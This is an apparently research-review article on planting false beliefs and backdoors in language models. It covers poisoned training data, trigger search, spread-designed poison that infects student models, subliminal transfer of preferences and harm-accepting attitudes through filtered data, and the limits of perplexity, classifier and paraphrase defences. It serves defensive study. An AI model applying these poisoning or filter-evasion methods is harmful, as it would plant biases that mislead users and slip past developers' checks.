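General benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a planted belief. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that placed the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the model preferred the false location in all 12 targeted tests. Only two of the 14,042 questions in the MMLU benchmark are directly about the spleen's location, and the model answered both correctly.

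Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked in *ToxScreen* what a tester could find without the training data or a trustworthy copy of the model. They put backdoors in about 800 models by fine-tuning them on data that was 1–10% poisoned. The tester can inspect a model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not what triggers it.

Simple search worked better than more sophisticated methods. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found it, and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the search list, an advantage that a real tester would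 lack.

The closest case to a planted belief had no trigger phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models to speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. In the strongest version for each of six base models, 55–100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. The researchers note that testers cannot find this attack by searching for tokens unless they already suspect its target, and the same would be true of the printer claim.

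ToxScreen reports that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points between some poisoned models and matched controls, while other benchmarks barely changed. But the score rose in some attacks and fell in others, and the tester in this scenario has no matched control. Such a shift might suggest that someone tampered with the model, but it would not identify the false claim.

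Testers can find much more if they have a copy of the model from before it was trained on the false claims. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) describe a method in *Localize-and-Detect* for finding unwanted content that appears whenever a fine-tuned model does a particular task, such as writing verse. The method compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks where they differ most. It then searches the answers for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. Testers don't need to know the task or the content in advance, but the method detects new content only if it appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task. The printer claim would appear in a much smaller share of answers to general shopping questions.

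Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered false facts without choosing a subject at all. They had the model continue openings such as "The" or "In", and amplified its differences from the earlier copy by scoring each possible next token as

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{after}} - \beta \log p_{\text{before}}$$

In the printer example, the clean model gave "Brand A" a probability of 0.02 and "Brand B" 0.05, while the poisoned model gave them 0.06 and 0.03. The poisoned model's odds of "Brand A" over "Brand B" are therefore 2 to 1, and setting *β* to 1, as in the experiment, raises them to 10 to 1.

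The researchers applied this to 20 models carrying false facts from Slocum and colleagues. In 16 of them, the generated text revealed specific details, such as exact numbers or the names of drugs. It also mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert whom the document-writing model had put into documents on unrelated subjects.

These comparisons would not work in the same way for a belief from pretraining. An assistant and the pretrained model it came from both hold the belief, so comparing them largely cancels it out. An earlier version saved during pretraining might lack the belief, but it would also differ in everything else the model had learned since. The belief may also leave fainter traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how training on a single subject shifts a model's internal states even on unrelated text, which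 can reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the training documents mostly removed this shift.

Slocum and colleagues found that simply asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to name the implanted fact. They attribute this to the many expressions of surprise in the synthetic documents. Fake reviews that present Brand A's reliability as common knowledge would not give the model the same cue.

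### Designing a test of persistence

To test whether the printer belief survives post-training, a researcher would ideally train a poisoned model and a matched control from scratch, with the control's planted pages favouring Brand B, and then give both identical post-training. Without the control, the researcher can easily mistake the effects of training in general for effects of the false text. For example, Tian and Rizoiu's 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.39 points on MMLU after training on the claim that Beijing is the capital of Spain, but the matched model, trained on text about Madrid, lost only 0.31 points less.

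Training another clean model with a different random seed would show how much two models disagree by chance. The poisoned run also needs to be repeated, because its results can vary. In the bushfire experiment, three runs with the same false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12 that asserted arson arrests.

As in the test suggested earlier for Apertus, the researcher would question every model after each training stage, using wordings that do not appear in the planted pages. The results should show which answer each model favours and by how much, and should count evasive answers separately. The questions should also go beyond the claim itself, for example by asking the assistant to write a purchasing plan for an office, or by giving it a repair record that favours Brand B to see whether it changes its advice.

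If the score is high at the end of pretraining and falls later, the matched control shows whether the belief weakened or the model became worse at the task. To test correction, the researcher would train both the clean and the poisoned model on true statements, and separate copies of each on an equal amount of unrelated text as a control. If the clean model can no longer do the task after correction, as happened with Llama in Tian and Rizoiu's study, a failure by the poisoned model is not evidence that the false belief remains.

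## How generated text carries a belief to another model

A false belief can pass from one model to another through generated text that contains it. If a teacher model's answer states that Brand A's printers are more reliable, a student model trained on that answer learns from it much as it would from a fake review. The answer may teach the claim more directly than the review would, because it has the form of an assistant's reply to a user.

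### Counting the infected examples

A rough estimate of how many of the student's training examples will contain the claim is

$$\text{expected infected examples} = N \times q \times s$$

where *N* is the number of prompts the teacher answers, *q* is the share of them that touch on the topic, and *s* is the chance that the teacher states the claim when the topic comes up. A stronger belief in the teacher raises only *s*. An attacker who posts fake reviews has no control over *N* or *q*, because the student's developer chooses the prompts.

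*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 4.3 million prompts from public datasets to estimate *q* for several planted claims, including an opinion of Donald Trump, a recommendation of OpenAI as the best technology company, and the false statement that the constant *e* is 3.14 (it is about 2.718). In Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset with 939,343 prompts, 0.09% of prompts touched on one topic and 0.24% on another. The share was 0.23% in HH-RLHF and 0.00% in OpenO1, a set of 3.2 million reasoning problems, though 0.00% could be up to 160 prompts before rounding.

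At a rate of 0.09%, Tulu 3 contains about 845 prompts on the topic. If the teacher states the claim in 80% of its answers to them, about 676 examples, or 0.07% of the dataset, contain it.

Liang and colleagues also measured infection directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned, then had it answer other prompts from the same datasets. They write that the infection rate stayed below 0.1%, but their results table includes higher rates. The rate for the false value of *e* was 0.22% or 1.10%, depending on the format of the planted text, and the rate for one backdoor reached 0.45%.

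They attribute the low rates to the scarcity of prompts on the planted topics, but this does not explain all their results. The OpenAI recommendation appeared in at most 0.06% of generated examples, but those teachers rarely gave it even when asked (on 0% or 5% of test questions). Because *s* was close to zero, infection would have been low with any set of prompts.

The 1.10% figure is too high for the formula. It came from the reasoning dataset, where almost no prompts were about *e*. Either the teacher brought up the false value while solving other problems, or the count missed problems whose solutions use *e*. A fuller estimate includes the chance *u* that the teacher states the claim in answer to a prompt on another topic:

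$$N \times \left[\,q\,s + (1-q)\,u\,\right]$$

In the Tulu 3 example, a *u* of one in a thousand would add about 938 infected examples, more than the 676 from prompts on the topic.

### A small share and a possible dose

Liang and colleagues conclude that training on generated text strongly resists ordinary poisoning. But a share of 0.07% may understate the risk if the number of infected examples matters more than their share, as it did in the backdoor study, where 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. If so, 676 infected examples could have a meaningful effect. This is an inference, since neither study trained a student on a large generated dataset containing a few hundred false statements.

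A chatbot's answers may not pass a planted belief to a student model, because they are usually much shorter than the 1,680-token documents in the backdoor experiments and the student may already have learned the truth in its own pretraining. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 documents to implant one false fact.

The printer claim would also produce far fewer infected examples than a claim about a famous politician. If one prompt in 100,000 compares the two brands, a dataset the size of Tulu 3 would have only about nine such prompts.

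The 80% chance is generous too. In the first section's example, the poisoned model answered "Brand A" 6% of the time and "Brand B" 3%. In 845 answers, it would make the false claim about 51 times and the true one about 25 times. The clean model would make the false claim about 17 times and the true one about 42 times. Most of the poisoned model's answers would make neither claim, but the training data for a student trained on the rest would contain the false claim twice as often as the true one.

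Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that *s* could be low for a belief planted in pretraining. They fine-tuned their poisoned models on chat and safety examples from the Olmo 3 project that contained no planted text. At the highest poisoning rate, planting had raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the planted side by 19.0 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. When the planted exchanges had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the largest model kept none of the effect.

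If a 2.6-point increase carried over to written answers, a teacher answering 845 prompts would favour the planted side about 22 more times than a clean teacher. Zhang and colleagues measured an increase of at most 25 points after both SFT and DPO, which would mean at most about 211 more times. Both estimates assume that the teacher would write the planted answer as often as it prefers that answer in a comparison of two prepared ones, so they are probably too high.

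### When the student's prompts match the poison

Transfer was much stronger in experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, where the student model trained on many prompts of the kind they had poisoned. They fine-tuned a teacher, Gemma 2 9B, on 10,000 examples, including 25 product review summaries that also recommended an invented shop called Gibble. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts, and the student, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the answers.

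When summarising new reviews, the teacher recommended Gibble 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. Neither mentioned it in other tasks. The student's prompts were divided equally among ten tasks, one of which was summarising reviews, so the estimate gives

$$5{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.694 = 347$$

infected examples, or 6.9% of the student's training data. The teacher had learned the behaviour from 25 examples and passed on about 14 times as many. If only 0.09% of the student's prompts had been review summaries, as with the rarer topic in Tulu 3, it would have seen about three.

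The larger dose may explain why the student recommended Gibble more often than its teacher. The 7.5-point difference is smaller than the variation the researchers report across three runs, but the student also exceeded the teacher in their tests with other models, including pairs from different model families. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rate rose from 93.2% in the teacher to 97.2% in the student. With a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, it rose from 55.6% to 74.6%. When the teacher states the planted content openly, the student does not need to share the teacher's architecture or starting weights to learn it.

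In another version, the researchers put the advertisement into 50 examples covering many tasks. The teacher then included it in 69.2% of its answers on the student's training tasks, so roughly 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained it. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher added the advertisement 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%.

A student can also learn a behaviour that involves no fixed phrase. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a teacher to suggest a meat dish when summarising reviews of recipes, including vegetarian ones. The teacher did so in 46.8% of summaries and its student in 72.4%. This behaviour is closer to a planted preference than a fixed phrase is, but the researchers tested only the summaries. A student that recommends Gibble in a summary might not favour it when asked to compare shops.

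Like Chaudhari et al., Liang et al. poisoned the teacher's fine-tuning data rather than its pretraining data, so neither study shows whether false web pages could produce a teacher that states the claim this readily.

### Poison designed to spread

Liang and colleagues also designed poison that makes a teacher state the claim in answers to unrelated prompts, which raises *u*. This poison increased infection to more than 50% in several settings, although it made up only 2% of the teacher's fine-tuning examples. In the strongest versions, the claim appeared in 62% of generated examples for the false value of *e*, 86% for the opinion of Trump and 88% for the OpenAI recommendation.

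Students trained on this text showed the planted behaviour at rates comparable to their teachers'. The researchers also repeated the process over five generations, training each model on text from the one before. Ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first generation, while poison designed to spread kept its effect throughout.

Such high infection rates are also easy to notice. In one case, a model drafting a letter to an estate agent inserted a remark that people believe Trump is a bad person. A developer who read even a few dozen answers would probably see the opinion recur. The phrase search by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, looks for this kind of repetition. A belief that appears only in answers about printers would be much harder to spot, but it would infect far fewer examples.

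### Filters on visible content

Because the claim appears in the text, a developer could try to remove it before training the student. One common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. By looking for sudden changes in perplexity within each example, Liang and colleagues flagged 87% of examples containing a crude version of their poison, but only 29% of those in which the claim blended better with the surrounding text. They also flagged 14% of clean examples.

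Chaudhari and colleagues found that perplexity did not help identify poisoned responses. Poisoned responses averaged 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter that discards unpredictable text would remove clean examples first. Three standard detectors of toxic, hurtful or prejudiced language did not usefully separate the two groups either. One classified 61.4% of the clean responses as negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones, possibly because a friendly shop recommendation softened the summary of a complaint.

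They then asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to rate each example for bias from 1 to 10. The poisoned examples scored about as low as clean examples from other tasks. However, they had revised the poisoned responses to make the bias hard to detect, and they tested the filters on the teacher's fine-tuning data. The filters might perform differently on text that the teacher writes for a student.

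Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the rating model specific rules for each task, such as a rule that a review summary must not recommend other products. That rule should catch the Gibble advertisement. A similar rule would not catch the printer claim, because an answer to a question about printer reliability is supposed to name a brand. The filter would need breakdown figures to check the claim against, much as the medical filter by Alber and colleagues needed a database of medical facts.

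### Mixing in clean data

A developer might instead dilute the teacher's answers with clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives an outdated name from an 1838 book. When Michael then asked general questions, 8.1% of the model's answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for users with other names.

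Their explanation is that the bird question and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can associate the old-fashioned style with either one. It tends to associate the style with the question. But the clean examples pair the same kind of question with modern answers, which leaves the name as the best predictor of the old style.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The share of the planted trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

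$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + r\,n_c)}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *r* runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for ones that match the poisoned examples except for the trigger and the trait. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated, it stays at 0.03.

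A planted belief has no trigger phrase, so it should not benefit in the same way. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from nine versions of another experiment, the planted behaviour disappeared in all nine. The training text in that experiment never stated the behaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about openly stated claims. The next section covers transfer through text of that kind.

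The subject of a prompt might also act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could happen when a developer trains one student on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those models had an unwanted trait, the student might learn to show it only in that model's specialty. Similarly, honest answers about cameras might teach a student to limit its preference for Brand A to printers. This would make the printer claim harder to find without weakening it.

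Unrelated clean data did not strengthen the backdoor in the bird experiment. But the poisoned examples had little effect on their own, so this result does not show that unrelated data can keep a student from learning something it otherwise would.

Clean data probably protects best when it covers the same subject as the planted claim, as in the correction experiments by Tian and Rizoiu. If the student's data contains 676 answers favouring Brand A, adding 676 honest answers to the same questions would make the best-fitting probability of the false claim 50%, by the formula given earlier for competing web pages. A million algebra solutions would not change that probability, although they might cause some forgetting. A developer who doesn't know about the planted claim can only cover its subject by luck or by using very broad data. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues also do not test pretraining,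 since their language-model results all come from fine-tuning two small models.

### Web pages rewritten for pretraining

Generated text also enters pretraining when developers use a model to rewrite web pages. If a page states the false belief, the rewritten version can repeat it even if the model doesn't hold that belief.

In the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues described earlier, the planted claim survived in 65.3% of the documents paraphrased in Wikipedia style. In about half of those, the rewriting had turned an odd-looking question and answer into ordinary prose. The researchers do not report whether the model omitted or corrected the claim in the remaining third of documents.

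Models probably don't often correct false input deliberately. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts up as sentences. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers had replaced the correct people, places or dates with wrong ones. The models scored only 0.049 points lower on the false lists, on a five-point scale of faithfulness to the list.

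Many of these facts were obscure, and even the best model correctly classified lists as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time. But the large models were almost as faithful to lists they had classified as false (4.92) as to those they had classified as true (4.94). In one of the occasional exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. A rewriting model might also correct a famous date, but it is much less likely to correct a claim about printer breakdowns.

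Some developers train rewriting models to preserve what a page says. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The reward favoured well-written text that kept the original's meaning, structure and approximate length, but it did not include a check against outside facts. The rewritten pages supported 95% of the key points in the originals. The method omitted up to 92% fewer points than prompting-only methods, including a Wikipedia-style method like the one Graf and colleagues tested. A planted claim might therefore survive this kind of rewriting more than 65.3% of the time, unless the model treats the comment as clutter. Yu and Xiong found that their model often removed irrelevant material such as advertisements.

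Rewriting can also bring back pages that a filter would have rejected. In one of their analyses, 63.5% of the rewritten text that passed the quality filter came from pages that had originally failed it. Graf and colleagues estimate that the quality classifier removed just over half of the planted pages that reached it. A developer who rewrote the removed pages and filtered them again might let some of the planted claims back in.

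Rewriting can put the same claim in the training data more than once. Yu and Xiong trained on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. Some pages could contribute both versions, since 36.5% of the selected rewritten text came from pages that had also passed the filter as originals. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), a blog post about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes rewriting informative text up to twice so that the training data includes the same fact in different words. If a developer kept a planted page and added two rewrites, each with a 65.3% chance of preserving the claim, the claim would appear 2.3 times on average. Comment sections are less likely than reference articles to be chosen for this kind of rewriting.

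The variety could matter as well as the number. Slocum and colleagues found that a model used a false fact more readily in related tasks when its training documents varied more. Rewriting could give an attacker some of that variety, even if every planted comment used the same wording. But none of these rewriting studies trained a model on rewritten false claims and tested what it believed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

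Some methods have a model write new questions and answers about a page. Yu and Xiong compared their approach with one of these methods and suggest that much of that method's benefit comes from the writing model's own knowledge. If that model favours Brand A, it could add the printer claim to text based on a page that doesn't contain it.

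## How a student can inherit a leaning its training text never states

In all the cases so far, the teacher wrote the claim down, so a developer could in principle find and remove it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's leaning from text unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

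### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student was a copy of the same model without the owl instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

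Students also picked up their teacher's preferences from computer code and simple worked mathematics. In another version of the experiment, the teacher was misaligned, and its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the traits they chose, such as a favourite animal or tree, were simple. None of these traits was a claim that could be true or false.

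### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning can occur in neural networks generally, as Graphcore's *Subliminal Learning* explains in a review of the paper. In simplified form, their argument starts with a teacher and a student that have identical weights. Fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a prompt *x* about numbers, this changes the teacher's output by roughly *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) records how sensitive the output is to each weight. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

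$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta$$

where *η* is the step size. To check whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The total is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ came from a training step that made "owl" more likely, a small enough step by the student also makes "owl" more likely or leaves its probability unchanged.

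For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its score for "owl" rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Its score for the number 7 rises by 1 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. Training the teacher on owls raises its weights by 0.2 and 0.1, which raises its owl score by 0.5 and its score for 7 by 0.1. Training the student to match the teacher's score for 7 raises the student's first weight by 0.05 and lowers its second by 0.05. The student's owl score therefore rises by 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's increase, although the student has trained only on the number 7.

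A student that starts from different weights might have to change other weights to match the teacher's score for 7, and those would have no particular connection to owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to "meaningless connections" that the teacher and student share.

This requirement means the number route would rarely pass on a belief planted in pretraining. Two assistants built from the same pretrained model would already share the printer belief, so the student would have nothing to inherit. If the assistants came from separate pretraining runs, their weights would differ, so lists of numbers should transfer little between them. The main exception is continual pretraining, where a developer might train one copy of a model on newer web pages that include the fake reviews, then use it to teach an older copy.

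### A shift that the student copies

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights, but in the owl experiment only the teacher's instructions changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal state in roughly the same direction on every prompt, a shift known as a steering vector. The student learns a similar shift by training on the teacher's numbers, and afterwards behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction itself.

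When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without the instruction, students did pick up the preference. Undoing the learned shift in a student removed more than half of the preference, so the shift explains much of the effect but not all.

The explanation also helps predict which preferences transfer. Adding the shift for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to a Qwen model never made it name that animal as its favourite, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

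Shifting a model towards cats has some effects related to cats and others that are quirks of that model. Filtering out references to cats leaves the quirks, which a different model doesn't share. When Blank and colleagues gave an OLMo model its own shift for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

A single false fact therefore seems harder to transmit than a preference. The instruction to love cats affects the model's state on every prompt, whereas the printer claim matters only for questions about printers. There may be no single shift in the model's state that represents "Brand A breaks down less often than Brand B". A general fondness for Brand A seems more likely to transfer, but Blank and colleagues tested neither.

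### The dispute over LoRA

Most of this research on open models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It leaves each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> unchanged, trains two much smaller matrices *A* and *B*, and adds their product:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions of change the addition can contain, and *α* sets its overall size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning in open models depends on this restriction.

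They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from teachers with different favourite animals. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning in three models and found no transfer of preferences.

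The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One group of students trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". At rank 32, these students named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, 19.9% under a prompt identifying them as ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt. When the researchers used the ChatGPT prompt for both training and testing, the figure was 97.9%. A preference that appears only under a particular prompt behaves more like a backdoor than a planted belief.

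The effect may not be just an artefact of low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues found it most consistently in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. They also found it in small, simple networks, where Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it did not depend on low-rank training. In language models, Blank and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could still teach a student the teacher's shift, though more weakly and less consistently.

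Negative results also depend on training settings. Blank and colleagues could not produce the effect with plain gradient descent, a simpler method than the one usually used to train language models. They report that another group succeeded after adjusting the settings, but they could not reproduce that result themselves. Even if the effect requires LoRA, Nief and colleagues note that commercial fine-tuning services commonly use it.

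### Looking for the signal

Reading the numbers will not reveal the preference, but a small share of the tokens carries much of the signal. Researchers call these divergence tokens, and they occur where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Leaving them out of the student's training largely suppresses the effect. But finding them requires comparison teachers with other preferences, so a developer needs some idea of what to look for.

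*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that estimate how much each training example or token contributed to a behaviour. These methods also require the tester to name the behaviour in advance. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest transferred a preference for dogs as strongly as the full dataset did. The same method separated influential tokens from the rest much less clearly for a preference for elephants. Ranking whole examples hardly worked in an OLMo model.

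It may be easier to inspect the finished student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. After a student learned an animal preference from numbers, an image generator that used the student to interpret its prompts drew that animal more often.

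### Ordinary answers and different model families

Lists of numbers are an unusual training set. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instead used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. They then discarded every answer in which a keyword search or a language model detected the target. The remaining answers included "59°" for a temperature conversion and "A software intermediary." for an explanation of an API.

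The other targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. After training, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. The preferences passed between model families, as an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, had reported "with some caveats". Cloud and colleagues had seen almost no transfer when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, but in this study answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1 and several open models. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 74%, while students trained on a neutral teacher's answers never did. Gemma 4, from the teacher's own family, named him only 6% of the time.

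The paper lists 11 defences that act on the training data, including a control that removes a random 10% of the examples. The others include filters for unusual words, filters that use a language model, paraphrasing and several statistical methods for finding outliers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target under the control and three of the strongest defences.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Filter told exactly how the attack works | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the planted data |
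|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Filtering and paraphrasing had a larger effect on this model than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. Paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan by more than two-thirds, and the classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin. But no defence worked for every target, and a real developer would not have examples of the planted data to train a classifier on.

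The student may be picking up faint meaning in these answers rather than quirks of the teacher model. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle word choices with the targets. Some answers that their filter caught fit this idea. The teacher that favoured the UK began a message of sympathy with "Oh, love, how dreadful" and listed "Bin liners" among things people forget when planning a party. Similar but subtler habits could have passed the filter, and any model that had read enough British English could learn from them. The preference also transferred better through open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such word choices.

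The explanation is untested, and one result is hard to reconcile with it. When the researchers biased the teacher with a steering vector and left its answers unfiltered, the answers openly praised the target but usually affected students less.

The strength of the effect depended on the share of biased answers. A mixture of 2,000 biased and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 biased and 6,000 clean. Adding clean answers should therefore weaken this kind of transfer. In the main experiments, every answer came from the biased teacher. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered.

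The open models in this study were trained with LoRA, so the results do not show whether the effect holds under full fine-tuning. The test also covers only preferences, and a student that names Reagan as its favourite has not necessarily learned anything false about him.

### Attitudes to harm in correct science answers

The teacher in *Phantom Transfer* got its bias from an instruction. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained the bias into the teacher, which is closer to a planted belief. They used 22 short scenarios to make one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another less willing. Both versions then answered the same science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

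They trained three smaller models from different developers or generations on these answers, then tested them on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For Granite, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The teachers' own rates differed by 31 percentage points, so most of that difference passed to the students.

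The attitude did not spread to every kind of safety behaviour, as students of the two teachers did not differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. The transfer was weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite students hardly differed.

Divergence tokens made up about 2% of the answers and included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce either gap much. Tang and Yen also had other models rewrite the answers, but students of the cautious teacher remained more cautious in every combination of rewriter and student.

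After distillation, DPO preference training on general safety data reduced the gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified teacher, but did not remove it. The gap fell from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite.

The teacher can pass on its leaning without writing the text. In a further experiment, students wrote their own answers, and the teacher only scored them by the probability it assigned to each. The harm-accepting teacher's students were again less cautious, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method in which a biased teacher scores existing preference data and researchers select the examples that best match its bias. A developer who inspected only text written by the teacher would miss both routes.

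These attitudes are still more general than a factual belief. A model that accepts more risk may reason a little differently about many subjects, so the difference could appear in its STEM answers. It is less clear how a correct solution to a chemistry problem would reveal which printer brand the teacher rates as more reliable.

### What probabilities reveal

Logit distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities, can pass on a leaning that the teacher's text hides. The student minimises

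$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *p<sub>T</sub>* and *p<sub>S</sub>* are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible next token *v*, *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the text before position *t*. The loss is zero only when the two models agree at every position.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "For reliability, choose Brand". A clean teacher gives "B" a probability of 0.97 and "A" 0.03. A teacher with a weak form of the printer belief gives "B" 0.80 and "A" 0.20. Both will probably write "B", and if they do, their text is identical. A student that starts with the clean teacher's probabilities and trains on this text becomes slightly more likely to answer "B".

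If the same student instead trains on the biased teacher's probabilities, its loss at this position is

$$0.80 \log \frac{0.80}{0.97} + 0.20 \log \frac{0.20}{0.03} \approx 0.23$$

The loss falls to zero only when the student also gives "A" a probability of 0.20, so the student learns the false leaning from an example that the teacher answered correctly.

The biased teacher writes the false answer, "A", one time in five, so enough samples of its text would reveal the same leaning. But if each prompt appears once, there is an 80% chance that the student never sees "A" for this prompt. If the developer always takes the teacher's most probable token, the student never sees it. In logit distillation, developers can also raise the temperature, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for "A" rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

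### A backdoor that passes through probabilities

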